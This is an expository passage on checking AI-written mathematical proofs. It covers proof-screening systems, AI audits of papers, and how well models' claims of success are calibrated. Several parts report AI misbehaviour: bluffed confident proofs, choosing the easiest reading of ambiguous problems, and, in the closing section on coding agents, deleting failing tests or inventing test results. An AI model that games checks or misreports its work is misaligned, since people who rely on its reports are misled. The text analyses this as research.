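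Thirty-two mathematicians met at Harvard in late October to discuss what should change. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends using formal proof to supplement existing practice, with experts in each subject guiding the libraries. It also recommends that departments give credit for more kinds of scholarly work, which might in time include explaining results produced by other people or by machines. The participants left the topic of publication for a possible later meeting.

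### DeMillo and Lipton's objection

Other mathematicians and computer scientists think that no set of release rules will fix the problem. In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process, in which they read the proof, criticise it, simplify it, teach it and use it elsewhere. They concluded that long mechanical proofs could not earn trust this way because nobody would read them. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply the argument to OpenAI's October release. They write that producing proofs now costs nothing, while the attention needed to judge them is as scarce as ever and will be used up by the sheer number of manuscripts.

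Machine-made proofs are cheap but not free. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate $100 to $1,000 of computing per October result, and ChatGPT's First Proof solutions cost about $12 each. Two or three experts had to read each of those solutions, so there is still an imbalance between producing proofs and checking them.

DeMillo and Lipton divide their case into three parts. The first is specification, or whether the formal statement matches what people mean. Their example is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube fits the formula, since 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Euler had assumed that solids have no holes or cavities, and mathematicians needed about a century to work out the right definition. A Lean proof based on a careless definition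 could mislead readers in the same way.

The evidence supports this concern. Meta's textbook project produced many unfaithful statements, and hardly anyone seems to have checked the thousands of lines of definitions behind Axiom's classification theorem. First Proof's referees found the same problem in ordinary prose, where one system proved a weaker theorem than Guth's and another did not address the problem at all. But Lean has accepted Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis, and an expert can quickly check both statements, so DeMillo and Lipton go too far when they predict that formal provers "will always report *FAILED*" for truly interesting theorems.

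The second part is regress, the problem of who checks the checker. Trusting a Lean proof requires trusting the kernel, the compiler that built it, and the operating system underneath. DeMillo and Lipton are right that the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture that Lean accepted in July shows kernels can fail.

Several of their other examples are weaker. They say readers must also trust the model's reasoning, but the kernel checks a proof without using any information about its origin. They blame shared blind spots for the failure of the second checker, nanoda, but its flaw was different and its developer had already fixed it. They also treat OpenAI's withdrawals as a sign that the automated pipeline is fragile. This is fair for the manuscripts, but none of the three had Lean code.

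Human refereeing has a chain of trust too, as the lost bar in Chapter 6 shows. Formal proofs have one practical advantage over refereeing, which can't be rerun. After developers fix a kernel, anyone can run old proofs through it again and see which ones fail.

The third part is utility. DeMillo and Lipton ask what use a correct proof is if nobody can read it. They write that if a graduate student can't get a new way of thinking from a manuscript, its utility is "effectively zero".

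For the August results, this has turned out to be wrong. One of them constructs a non-sofic group, which is a group that finite permutations can't approximate in a certain sense. Sienicki and Sienicki list two later papers that use its method. Francesco Fournier-Facio found a different source of examples through the same criterion, and Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom examined the mechanism and built more examples. Another August result says that it is hard to approximate the closest point of a lattice within a factor of n^(1/400). A follow-up by Song raised the factor to almost n^(1/8). For n = 100 million, this raises it from about 1.05 to nearly 10. If the definitions and assumptions match, Song's stronger theorem also implies OpenAI's, which supports it more than a favourable referee report would.

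DeMillo and Lipton could reply that people had to extract these ideas before they became useful, and their paper allows for that. There were also only ten August results, so experts could give each one some attention. Their argument is stronger for a typical October manuscript, which may never have a careful reader.

The Riemann hypothesis is a harder case for the 1979 thesis itself, because within a day the Lean and Mathlib communities expressed full confidence in a proof that nobody had read. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) defends a more careful version of the thesis, which accepts that machine checking works but holds that it can't make a proof trustworthy without readers, and that somebody still has to judge whether a formal object means what people think it means. The Riemann proof fits the claim about meaning much better than the claim about readers. The many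 people who checked it did take part in a social process, but they checked the statement and the software and left the argument for later.

DeMillo and Lipton end by challenging the laboratories to choose one theorem and send someone to explain it and take questions at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, which accepts all reasonable abstracts for short talks. The talk would quickly show whether anyone at the laboratory understands the proof, something referees have always been able to assume of an author. It couldn't establish that a 199-page proof is correct.

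## Using AI to screen proofs before experts read them

Refereeing the whole October release at First Proof's rate would take hundreds of experts. Experts could cover more of it if an AI system first discarded most of the wrong proofs. But the system might also discard some correct ones, and a discovery could be lost without anyone having read it.

### Two error rates

The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct proofs that a screen rejects. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of incorrect proofs it rejects. A good screen has a low FNR and a high TNR.

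Suppose a model produces 1,000 candidate proofs, of which 100 are right, and a screen has an FNR of 5% and a TNR of 80%:

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Rejected | 5 | 720 | 725 |
| Passed to experts | 95 | 180 | 275 |

Experts now have about a quarter as much to read. But only 35% of the proofs they read are correct, so most still contain errors. They read about 2.9 proofs for each correct one, compared with 10 before.

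Overall accuracy would be a bad goal for a screen. A screen that rejects everything is right 90% of the time, compared with 81.5% for the screen in the table, but it never finds a proof.

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, give a general formula. If a share p of the candidates is right, the number of proofs experts read for each right one is

1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) / (p(1 − FNR)).

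The number of proofs experts must read for each right one depends heavily on p. If only 10 of the 1,000 candidates were right, the same screen would leave experts with about 22 proofs for each right one. To bring that back down to 2.9, the screen would need to reject about 98% of the wrong proofs.

### OSVerify

The simplest screen asks a model many times whether a proof is correct and rejects the proof if enough of the answers are no. Extra votes give a better estimate of how often the model would reject the proof, but they don't make the model better at finding errors. When Nie and colleagues tried this on research problems with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the screen rejected 35.6% of incorrect proofs with both 16 and 64 votes, while rejecting at most 5% of correct ones.

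Their own system, OSVerify, came out in October 2026. It relies on the idea that checking an alleged error is easier than finding one:

1. A model splits the proof into two parts at a suitable break, then splits each part again unless it is already short enough.
2. A proposer looks for errors in the whole proof and in each part, always with the full text available. For each suspected error, it explains why the proof might fail.
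3. A validator looks at one suspected error at a time and decides whether it is unreal, minor or substantial. It does this 16 times for each error.
4. The proof's score is the highest share of "substantial" votes that any single error received. If the score reaches a threshold, the screen rejects the proof.

One upheld accusation is enough to reject a proof, so the validator has to be reliable. If a correct proof receives ten false accusations and the validator independently upholds each with a probability of 1%, the proof has almost a 10% chance of being rejected. Nie and colleagues therefore also trained a version of the validator on 1,687 examples. In slightly more than half of them, the alleged error was minor or didn't exist.

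They deliberately tested OSVerify with weak models, to imitate problems too hard for the model checking them. Putnam100 has solutions to problems from an American university competition, Hard2Verify has AI-written solutions to other difficult problems, and FirstProof-Eval has solutions to the 20 problems from First Proof's two batches. The last three columns give the TNR with gpt-oss-120b when the FNR is at most 5%.

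| Test set | Right | Wrong | Voting | OSVerify | With trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 | 50 | 58 | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify | 37 | 163 | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval | 35 | 59 | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

On average, OSVerify leaves experts with 46% fewer wrong proofs to read than voting does, or 57% fewer with the trained validator. OSVerify also beat voting when both used the same number of tokens, so the extra computing isn't the reason for the improvement.

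The FirstProof-Eval results are the most relevant to research. With a true negative rate of 58%, the screen in the worked example would pass 378 wrong proofs along with the 95 right ones, so experts would read about five proofs for each right one.

The Putnam100 results probably overstate how well the method works. All the correct solutions there are official ones and all the wrong ones come from AI models, so a screen could do well partly by recognising a style or a familiar solution. The 5% limit is also imprecise with only 35 correct proofs. It allows one rejection, and a screen with a true FNR of 10% would still meet it about one time in eight.

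Nie and colleagues also chose each threshold using the same solutions they tested on, which a real user couldn't do. To avoid this on Putnam100, they set the threshold using 100 other correct solutions. OSVerify then rejected 2 of the 50 correct solutions and 45 of the 58 wrong ones, while voting rejected none. They report no such test on research problems.

On real research, this time using frontier models, OSVerify found mathematical mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints it checked. Each preprint presented a solution to a central problem in its area. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions held after corrections.

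This is excellent proofreading, but a laboratory that used the same tool to automatically discard every paper with a confirmed mistake would have thrown out 11 papers whose main results could be saved. It makes more sense to send the list of errors back to the author or model for repair, and reject only what nobody can fix. OSVerify has worked well in a similar role. Nie and colleagues paired it with a problem-solving AI agent. The two systems produced proofs of three open statements in relative Langlands duality, a part of the Langlands program, and experts confirmed all three.

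### Making a model write out every step

A model can also check a proof by trying to explain it. For *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Sun (2026) built an agent that has to write out each step of a proof in detail. If the agent can't write out a step, that step may have a gap.

Every step starts as "open". The agent sorts what the step relies on into three lists: statements from the proof itself, outside theorems, and trivial background such as basic logic. For each outside theorem, it must supply a proof or a precise source, and also check that the theorem's conditions hold. This is a good defence against invented theorems, like the one ChatGPT attributed to Larry Guth in First Proof's second batch.

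The agent marks a step "verified" only when all of this is complete. To mark a step "flawed", it must find an explicit mistake, such as a false statement, and then investigate whether its own objection holds up. It accepts the proof if every step is verified, and rejects it if it confirms a flaw or makes no progress for five rounds in a row. The instructions also forbid it from replacing a step with a different argument, so it can't silently repair the proof as ChatGPT did when Bastounis and colleagues asked for a Lean translation.

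Sun tested the agent on 21 AI-written proofs from First Proof's first batch, of which 11 were right and 10 were wrong. The table gives averages over three runs. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent.

| Method | Right proofs passed (of 11) | Wrong proofs caught (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.33 | 7.67 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 7.33 | 8 |
| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 |
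| Sun's agent | 8 | 10 |

The agent got 18 of the 21 verdicts right, the same as reading one sentence at a time. It caught every wrong proof but rejected 3 of the 11 right ones, a false negative rate (FNR) of 27%. (Sun uses the opposite labels and calls an accepted wrong proof a false negative.) That rate is far too high for a first screen, but it might be acceptable for someone deciding whether to build on a result, for whom accepting a wrong proof is worse than rejecting a right one.

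The three mistaken rejections all involved conventions that specialists leave unstated. Two were of proofs for the same problem, which involved dividing by the diagonal entries of a positive semidefinite matrix. The agent objected because such a matrix can have a zero on its diagonal, but experts in the area assume that the entries are positive. Although the text omitted this assumption, the proof was otherwise sound and needed only one extra sentence.

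Sun got even better results with a much simpler method. When he asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps", instead of asking whether each proof was correct, it judged all 21 proofs correctly. He suspects the model had learned from public material about First Proof, which is plausible because the problems and the experts' comments are online. But if he is wrong, changing the prompt works better than his whole procedure. A test on unpublished proofs could show whether he is right.

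### Checking papers by people

AI can also screen human work. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker on GPT-5 to look for mistakes in published AI papers. More recent models can search for errors in research mathematics.

Tim Gehrunger, a postdoc at ETH Zurich, and four colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems from arXiv papers and look for explicit counterexamples. They then had each counterexample verified and graded. He gives the results in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026):

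| Worst problem found | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.67% | 60.58% |
| Literal gap, but the meaning is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Error with a simple repair | 30.49% | 16.06% |
| Central claim needs reworking | 5.95% | 1.46% |

These figures are about false theorems. A true theorem has no counterexample, so this method will miss any mistake in its proof.

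The number of papers with major errors fell from 39 to 2. At the earlier rate, about 8 of the 137 later papers would have had a major error, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall, but the new rate is very uncertain. Gehrunger thinks some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. Many colleagues have told him they do this, and more than a quarter of arXiv papers in the later period acknowledged using AI.

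He also suggests that errors may be harder for a model to spot in arguments that are partly AI-generated. The mix of subjects may have changed as well. Even if his main explanation is right, the improvement may be smaller than the fall suggests, because authors who check their drafts with a similar model will remove the errors that GPT-6.1 Sol can find and leave the ones it can't.

In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes a smaller, less formal trial. He used AI to check a few dozen published papers in his own areas. It flagged mistakes in five, and he confirmed all five himself. One was in a proof from his own 2023 paper, where ChatGPT found a problem his co-author had pointed out a few months earlier. That theorem still seems to hold, but some of the other flags were counterexamples to published theorems.

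Five out of five is encouraging, but it's a small number, and Castillo-Ramirez doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed. He values the flags mainly because they take little time to check. If someone tells him that a lemma fails for n = 2 and shows why, he can confirm it in minutes, whereas checking every proof in a paper could take weeks. He suggests that journals offer an AI check at submission and let referees examine any concrete objections.

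### Masullo's draft proof

A counterexample search would be little use on Alessandro Masullo's draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, because Alpöge's certificate shows that much of the claimed result is true. The question is whether Masullo's argument works. The 940-page draft took 12 years of work without AI. According to 凤凰网's *AI六周，人类十二年* (2026), a Chinese news report, it covers a somewhat wider range of functions than Alpöge's proof. A repaired version would therefore still be valuable.

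Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, posted the draft a few hours after Alpöge's release. In *Hurried Announcement* (Vakil, 2026), he wrote that Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, had studied it closely for months and that it was "so far looking good". The plan had been to spend another year polishing it and show it to more experts before announcing it. About eight hours later, Vakil added a note, quoted by Torres, that several people had reported problems they found with the help of different AI models.

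The draft's claim is still unproven. According to IANS (2026), Vakil said the problems must be resolved before anyone can accept the proof. A blog post, Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes Conrad as saying the manuscript is "undergoing major revision". No public repair or withdrawal seems to have appeared since then.

The AI models found problems in a 940-page manuscript within hours, which few human readers could do. That doesn't show they understood the draft better than Conrad did. 凤凰网 reports that he and Masullo already knew of scattered gaps, and the problems the models reported may include some of these. It is also unclear whether any of the reported problems is fatal. The 11 OpenAI preprints also had real mistakes, but their main results survived.

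### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

If several AI reviewers find nothing wrong with a proof, you can multiply their error rates only if their mistakes are independent. For example, if three reviewers each miss 20% of fatal errors, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same error 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time.

Now suppose that 10% of fatal errors are invisible to all three reviewers, and each reviewer independently misses one in nine of the rest. Each still misses 20% overall, but about 10% of errors now get past all three, more than twelve times as many as before. Adding a hundred similar reviewers would barely help.

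AI reviewers probably share blind spots like this because they learn from much of the same text. Repeated votes by one model have even more blind spots in common, which may be why voting stopped improving in Nie and colleagues' tests. In Sun's experiment, the three simpler methods used closely related OpenAI models, and all three repeatedly accepted the same wrong proof, which looked rigorous.

Using models from different companies helps less than you might hope. Nie and colleagues describe a mistake in an early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years. Human reviewers missed it, as did Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro over 12 rounds of review, but OSVerify found it. Since OSVerify also runs on language models, changing how you ask a model to look for errors may matter as much as adding another model.

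Agreement can also be misleading when models object to a proof. Sun's simpler methods repeatedly flagged the same unstated conventions in correct proofs. But a person can check an objection because it points to a specific place, while a report of no errors gives them nothing specific to check.

Tianle Liu, a statistician at the University of North Carolina, was suitably cautious about AI audits when he posted an AI-assisted proof in August. In *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n²) Steps*, Liu (2026) studies a way of making a random rotation in n dimensions. At each step, you pick two coordinates at random and rotate their plane through a random angle. Such a rotation has n(n − 1)/2 degrees of freedom and each step supplies only one angle, so you need at least that many steps. Liu's theorem is that a constant multiple of this number is enough to get very close to a uniformly random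 rotation. The previous best bound had an extra factor of log n.

Liu worked on the proof with OpenAI's Codex for about three days, then spent about another day repairing and checking it. Some of the AI agents had the job of finding flaws in the argument, and he removed several claims after they found counterexamples. A collaborator later ran two more audits with Claude Opus 5.

He writes that he treated agreement among AI agents as "evidence for further checking, not as a proof by itself". He had personally reviewed the theorem, the cited sources and the main structure of the argument, but had not finished checking the long technical parts line by line. He therefore called the paper a "preliminary proof report" and asked readers to report errors. This account of what he had and hadn't checked is more useful to an expert than a list of audits the proof has passed, because nobody has measured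 how often wrong proofs pass such audits.

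## Whether models are right when they say they have succeeded

Liu told his readers which parts of his proof he had checked and which he hadn't. An AI system usually just reports that it has proved the theorem, fixed the bug or run the experiment. If these reports were reliable, experts could read only the claimed successes. Several groups have compared such claims in mathematics with experts' verdicts. The share that held up ranges from 6.5% to 100%, depending on the system, the problems and what counted as success.

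### Four kinds of success claim

People often treat four different things as a model's claim to have succeeded:

- A sentence in the reasoning trace, such as "this completes the proof". The model may write it about an approach that it abandons a page later.
- A stated probability, such as "I am 90% sure that this proof is correct". A model usually gives one only if somebody asks.
- A final answer that the model offers as a solution. This is a yes-or-no claim, with no degree of confidence attached.
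- A laboratory's decision to publish. People make this decision, often after experts have read the answer.

A model's claims of success as it works, its stated confidence, its decision to submit and the laboratory's decision to publish can easily disagree. A model might write "this completes the proof" forty times, give its final version a 70% chance of being correct and submit it as a solution, and the laboratory might then decide not to publish it. If a laboratory publishes only the proofs its experts believe, a high success rate among its published proofs reflects the experts' judgement as well as the model's.

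### Calibration, precision and the Brier score

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that nine in ten of the claims it makes at 90% confidence are right. Precision is the share of success claims that are right, and you can measure it without stated probabilities. A system that offers 20 solutions, 15 of them right, has a precision of 75%. Precision doesn't count the problems on which a system gives up, so you also need to know how often it claims success.

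The Brier score measures how accurate stated probabilities are. It is the average squared difference between each claim's stated probability and its outcome (1 if the claim is right, 0 if it is wrong), so lower is better. Giving 100% to every right claim and 0% to every wrong one scores 0, and always saying 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a share p of the claims is right and the model gives every claim the same probability q. The Brier score is then

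p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The last term penalizes poor calibration and is zero when q = p. To reduce the other term, the model has to give higher probabilities to its correct proofs than to its incorrect ones.

### First Proof's first batch

The first batch of *First Proof* is a small example. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posted ten questions from their own research on February 5, 2026. They had already proved each answer in about five pages or less, and they kept the proofs encrypted until the night of February 13.

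They also tried the questions on two public models, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. The models could produce "confident proofs to every problem", but only those for problems 9 and 10 were correct (Howlett, 2026, *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*).

Nobody recorded a probability for these proofs. As an illustration, if each had carried 90% confidence, the two right claims would contribute 0.1² = 0.01 each and the eight wrong ones 0.9² = 0.81 each, which average to a Brier score of 0.65. Giving every proof 20% would have scored 0.16. The difference of 0.49, or (0.9 − 0.2)², is the penalty for overconfidence.

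You could only pick 20% after seeing the results, and using it for every problem wouldn't help you decide which proof to read first. A forecaster who put 90% on problems 9 and 10 and 5% on the other eight would have scored 0.004.

The organisers' notes show that "every problem" combines several runs of two models. On problem 6, which asks whether a certain constant exists, Gemini claimed a proof but was vague about how to finish it. ChatGPT said it could not solve the problem, but correctly proved that the constant could be at most 1/2. Problem 2 asks for a single function that works in every case. Some runs built a different function for each case, which is much easier, and some of those noted that they had solved a weaker problem. Leaving out problem 6 only lowers the assumed score to 0.63, but the notes show that public models did sometimes admit failure.

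The prompts may have discouraged such admissions. Both asked for "a rigorous and complete answer" and told the model that the question had such an answer. Neither asked how confident the model was or said that it could give up. The test therefore shows what a mathematician gets from an ordinary request for a proof, and a different prompt might have produced more admissions.

Some of the wrong proofs failed in ways that were easy to miss. In problem 8, which concerns surfaces with flat faces, one proof used neighbourhoods of the edges that did not overlap those of the corners. This is impossible because every edge ends at a corner, but the organisers had to read carefully to find the mistake. In problem 4, ChatGPT collected standard facts for three pages, then asserted without details that a certain calculation would finish the proof.

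On problem 9, the model found the algebraic relations that the question asked for in one run, but claimed in others that none existed. This contradiction was enough to show that some of its claims were wrong. Repeated runs are an easy way to get a rough estimate of confidence on yes-or-no questions, although a model can also give the same wrong answer every time.

### OpenAI's submissions

OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems just after the deadline. Howlett reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he and his colleagues believed six of them had "a high chance of being correct". On February 20, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reduced the number to five (problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10). The company no longer believed its proof for problem 2 after reading the organisers' comments and other mathematicians' analysis.

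Later assessments match the revised list. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that five of OpenAI's proofs appeared to be correct. In June, Sun described an expert consensus that the proofs for problems 4 and 6 were correct, and treated the proof for problem 2 as flawed.

Five out of six is 83%, which fits "a high chance" well, but six claims are too few to say much about calibration. If only 60% of such claims were right in the long run, OpenAI would still get at least five out of six right about 23% of the time. If 95% were right, it would get five or fewer right about 26% of the time.

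These six claims also came from the company, which had advice from outside experts. The model made ten attempts, and about half appear to be right. The announcement doesn't give the model's own confidence in any of them.

Besides choosing the best of a few attempts on some problems, staff prompted successive versions of a model still in training, and sometimes suggested that it retry strategies that had looked promising. After experts commented on some proofs, staff asked the model to expand or clarify parts of them. OpenAI acknowledged that this "fast sprint" was not as clean as a controlled evaluation. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* adds that the researchers kept no clear records of the transcripts. They later developed a technique meant to give similar results without human help, but had tried it on only one of the proofs.

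Choosing the best attempt can improve the published results a lot without making the model's claims more reliable. Suppose a model is right in 30% of its attempts, and experts can always recognise a correct proof. With three independent attempts per problem, they would have a correct proof to publish for 66% of the problems, but 70% of the proofs the model offered them would still be wrong.

### Aletheia and the option of giving up

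Google DeepMind built its mathematics agent, Aletheia, to return nothing when it can't find a convincing proof. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent's three parts: a generator that writes a proof, a verifier that checks it, and a reviser that tries to repair it. These steps repeat until the verifier approves a proof or the agent reaches a limit on attempts.

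*Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes how two versions of the Aletheia agent, A and B, worked on the first batch of FirstProof problems without human help. Both returned solutions to the same six problems and nothing for problems 1, 3, 4 and 6. At least two academic mathematicians, some with ties to Google, assessed the solutions to each problem. They counted a solution as correct if a journal could publish it after minor revisions.

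| Problem | Aletheia A | Aletheia B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Correct | Misread the question |
| 7 | Critically flawed | Correct |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct according to 5 of 7 experts |
| 9 | Correct | Correct |
| 10 | Correct | Correct |

Eight of the 12 solutions were right, or nine counting the disputed one, for a precision of 67% or 75%. DeepMind's headline result of six solved problems is based on the better solution to each problem. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the better solution "draws upon our own expertise".

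A separate Gemini prompt graded the solutions before any expert saw them. It gave ten of the 12 its top verdict, "flawless, completely rigorous, and requires no changes". The experts accepted seven of these ten, were split on one and rejected two, so even the top verdict was right only 70–80% of the time. Its accuracy was lower still if "flawless" is taken literally, because the experts used a looser standard.

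The flawed proof for problem 7 shows how a wrong claim can go undetected. It relies on a fact about symmetries that pair up the points of a shape and leave none in place. In a finite shape, such a symmetry also pairs up the corners, edges and faces, so Euler's V − E + F must be even. For a cube, pairing opposite points turns 8 − 12 + 6 = 2 into 4 − 6 + 3 = 1. You can't simply halve the count if the shape has infinitely many pieces, and the proof never established that its shape was suitably finite. The organisers had seen the same mistake in their own tests of public models, and three of the AI screens in Sun's experiment repeatedly accepted this proof.

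Problem 7 needed about ten times as much computing as any problem Aletheia had worked on before, partly because the verifier took more rounds to approve a proof. Extra rounds can make an approval less trustworthy. If a verifier mistakenly approves 5% of wrong drafts, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it approves at least one of 20 wrong drafts is 64%. One flawed proof doesn't show that the extra rounds led to a mistaken approval here, but a reader should check how many drafts the verifier rejected first.

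None of the experts found an error in version B's argument for problem 8, but most thought parts of it were vague, and they disagreed about whether the missing details counted as minor revisions. Anyone measuring calibration should therefore decide what counts as right before looking at the proofs.

It's harder to judge the cases where Aletheia returned no solution, because nobody has reported grading the drafts it discarded. We therefore can't tell whether it withheld any correct proofs. The discarded drafts include one by version B for problem 3, which the final Gemini check rejected. In some cases Aletheia reported that it had found no solution, while in others it ran out of time, which involves no judgement about a proof. OpenAI's model solved problems 4 and 6, so an AI system could solve them at the time. Neither company solved problems 1 and 3.

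Aletheia seems to give up more often when problems are harder. In tests that DeepMind reported in February, it answered 29 of 30 olympiad-level problems and scored 98.3% on those 29. On an internal set of PhD-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60% and was right on more than 82% of those.

### 212 claimed solutions to Erdős problems

An earlier version of Aletheia did much worse on problems that nobody had prepared for the purpose. From December 2 to 9, 2025, DeepMind ran it on the 700 problems that Thomas Bloom's website then listed as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report that 212 responses came back as potentially correct. Mathematicians couldn't give a clear verdict on 12 of these, and graded the other 200:

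| Verdict | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but for an unintended version of the problem | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

The precision of Aletheia's claims was 31.5% if any valid proof counts, but only 6.5% if the proof has to answer the intended question. Some of this difference came from how the problems were posed. Nobody had given Aletheia the website's conventions for technical terms, and some problems contained mistakes. For problem 75, it solved a non-trivial question exactly as Erdős had stated it in a paper, but outside experts concluded that he had misstated it. But Feng and colleagues found that when a question was ambiguous, Aletheia tended to choose the interpretation that was easiest to answer.

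"Solved an open problem" also implies that the solution is new. Feng and colleagues at one point counted nine new solutions by Aletheia, but the count fell to five as they searched the literature and consulted more experts. The February 11 paper introducing Aletheia lists four, because an earlier solution to one of those five problems had turned up. If a success has to be new as well as correct, four of the 200 responses (2%) qualify.

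Between December and February, the share of valid solutions rose from 31.5% to at least 67%. Feng and colleagues see this as a promising increase in accuracy, and they had improved both the agent and the models behind it. But the two sets of problems were also very different, since every First Proof question had a short proof, whereas many Erdős problems may be beyond current methods. A verifier's precision falls when a smaller share of the drafts it checks are correct.

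The mathematicians didn't have time to read Aletheia's output on the other 488 problems. The study therefore provides a lot of evidence about how often Aletheia's claims were wrong, but none about how many correct proofs it rejected.

### Why a model may believe a wrong proof

The paper introducing Aletheia reports that a model can find flaws it missed while writing a proof if it checks the finished proof separately from its reasoning trace. Feng and colleagues suggest that the model may miss these flaws at first because training rewards guessing or bluffing, or because a long trace gives misleading support to its conclusion, so that the model rates a wrong proof as more likely to be right.

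You could test the second explanation by checking whether a different model approves more wrong proofs with the trace than without it. If it did, the trace itself would be part of the problem. Feng and colleagues don't settle the question, but separate checking is useful either way.

*QED* reports that when the same model wrote and checked proofs in separate calls, it still missed subtle flaws in its own work. The system therefore checks proofs in stages. It first compares the theorem word for word with the original problem and checks the citations, and only then goes through the argument step by step.

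In the June 2026 version, GPT-5.5 wrote 214 candidate proofs and used this procedure to accept 17, all of which experts also accepted. This is the best precision among these studies, and it suggests that a model can check its own proofs well if the checking is properly organised.

Seventeen proofs is still a small sample. Even if 16% of the proofs that the system accepts were wrong, all 17 would be right about one time in twenty. QED solved only 5 of the 18 research projects in the study, so several of the 17 proofs may be for the same problem, which would make them weaker evidence. The developers also don't report how many of the 197 rejected proofs were right.

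Researchers can also measure a model's confidence from its internal activations. Boppana and colleagues trained probes that could often predict a model's final answer before it appeared in the text. But a model can be confident in a wrong answer, so a probe that predicts the answer doesn't necessarily predict whether it's right. To train a probe to predict whether a proof is correct, researchers would need a large set of proofs that experts had already graded, and would then have to test the probe on new kinds of problems.

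Training can also give a model an incentive to admit failure. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, guessing never scores worse than admitting failure. Suppose instead that a wrong answer loses c points, while admitting failure still earns zero. If a model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p)c points on average, which is better than admitting failure only if p is above c/(1 + c). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 point and 90% for a penalty of 9 points.

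Trainers could also ask the model for the probability that it is right and use the Brier score as a penalty, because the model gets the best expected score by giving its true chance. Either method needs a grader that can recognise wrong proofs. Otherwise, the model can earn points by making its mistakes harder to see.

James R. Lee, a researcher at OpenAI, said in February that the model the company was then training should be able to think for many hours and "remain highly confident in its conclusions". That would make the model more useful if its success rate rose with its confidence, but otherwise more misleading.

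### The unpublished attempts from October

OpenAI's October release is far larger than any of these studies, but it can't show whether the model's claims were calibrated. OpenAI published results on 372 of about 4,000 problems and hasn't said what the model claimed about the others.

Two very different models could have produced the same release. For simplicity, assume that all 372 results are right (OpenAI has withdrawn three manuscripts), that the model solved nothing else, and that it attached 90% confidence to every claim:

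| | Cautious model | Overconfident model |
|---|---|---|
| Problems it claims to have solved | 372 | 4,000 |
| Claims that are right | 372 | 372 |
| Precision | 100% | 9% |
| Brier score | 0.01 | 0.74 |

Outsiders would see the same papers from the cautious model as from the overconfident one. OpenAI could publish whatever the cautious model claimed, but people or other programs would have to find the overconfident model's 372 good results among 4,000.

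A success rate also depends on who picks the problems. Leech and colleagues point out that 372 out of 4,000, or about 9%, is well below the 45% rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement. OpenAI may have given the model harder problems, so the lower rate doesn't necessarily mean the model got worse.

OpenAI could answer the calibration question without publishing every attempt. It could report, for a random sample of 100 unpublished attempts, how many ended with a claim of success and how many of those claims were wrong. This would estimate the share of false claims with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. Ideally, OpenAI would also release any probabilities the model gave before people saw the results.

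Others have already done parts of this. In First Proof's second batch, the organisers ran the systems themselves and graded every solution, so no company could leave out its failures. In the first batch, the DeepMind team emailed the organisers its solutions and its estimate of which were correct less than an hour before the deadline, so it couldn't quietly improve the estimate after the official answers came out.

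### Agents that report finished code and experiments

Success reports about code and experiments can go wrong in more ways, because the agent also has to describe what it did. Suppose an agent reports that its repair to a program passes all 200 tests. If the report is misleading, there are at least three possible explanations:

- The agent ran the tests on an old copy of the program by mistake. This is an honest error.
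- The agent deleted the tests that failed. The report that all tests pass may now be literally true, but the agent cheated.
- The agent never ran the tests. It invented the result.

Rerunning the original tests could expose the faulty repair in all three cases, but you would need the record of the agent's actions to determine which explanation was right. You also need that record to verify an experiment, because someone has to check that the agent ran it, that the reported numbers match the output, and that the experiment tests the claim.

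Researchers should measure cheating and honest error separately, because an agent can be prone to one and not the other. A weak agent may often misread its results without ever altering a test, while a strong agent may solve most tasks properly and cheat only on the ones it can't solve. The strong agent's reports would be right more often, but they would be least trustworthy on the hardest tasks.

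The best reports separate what the agent has done from what still needs checking, as one of the agents on Anthropic's Fermat project did.

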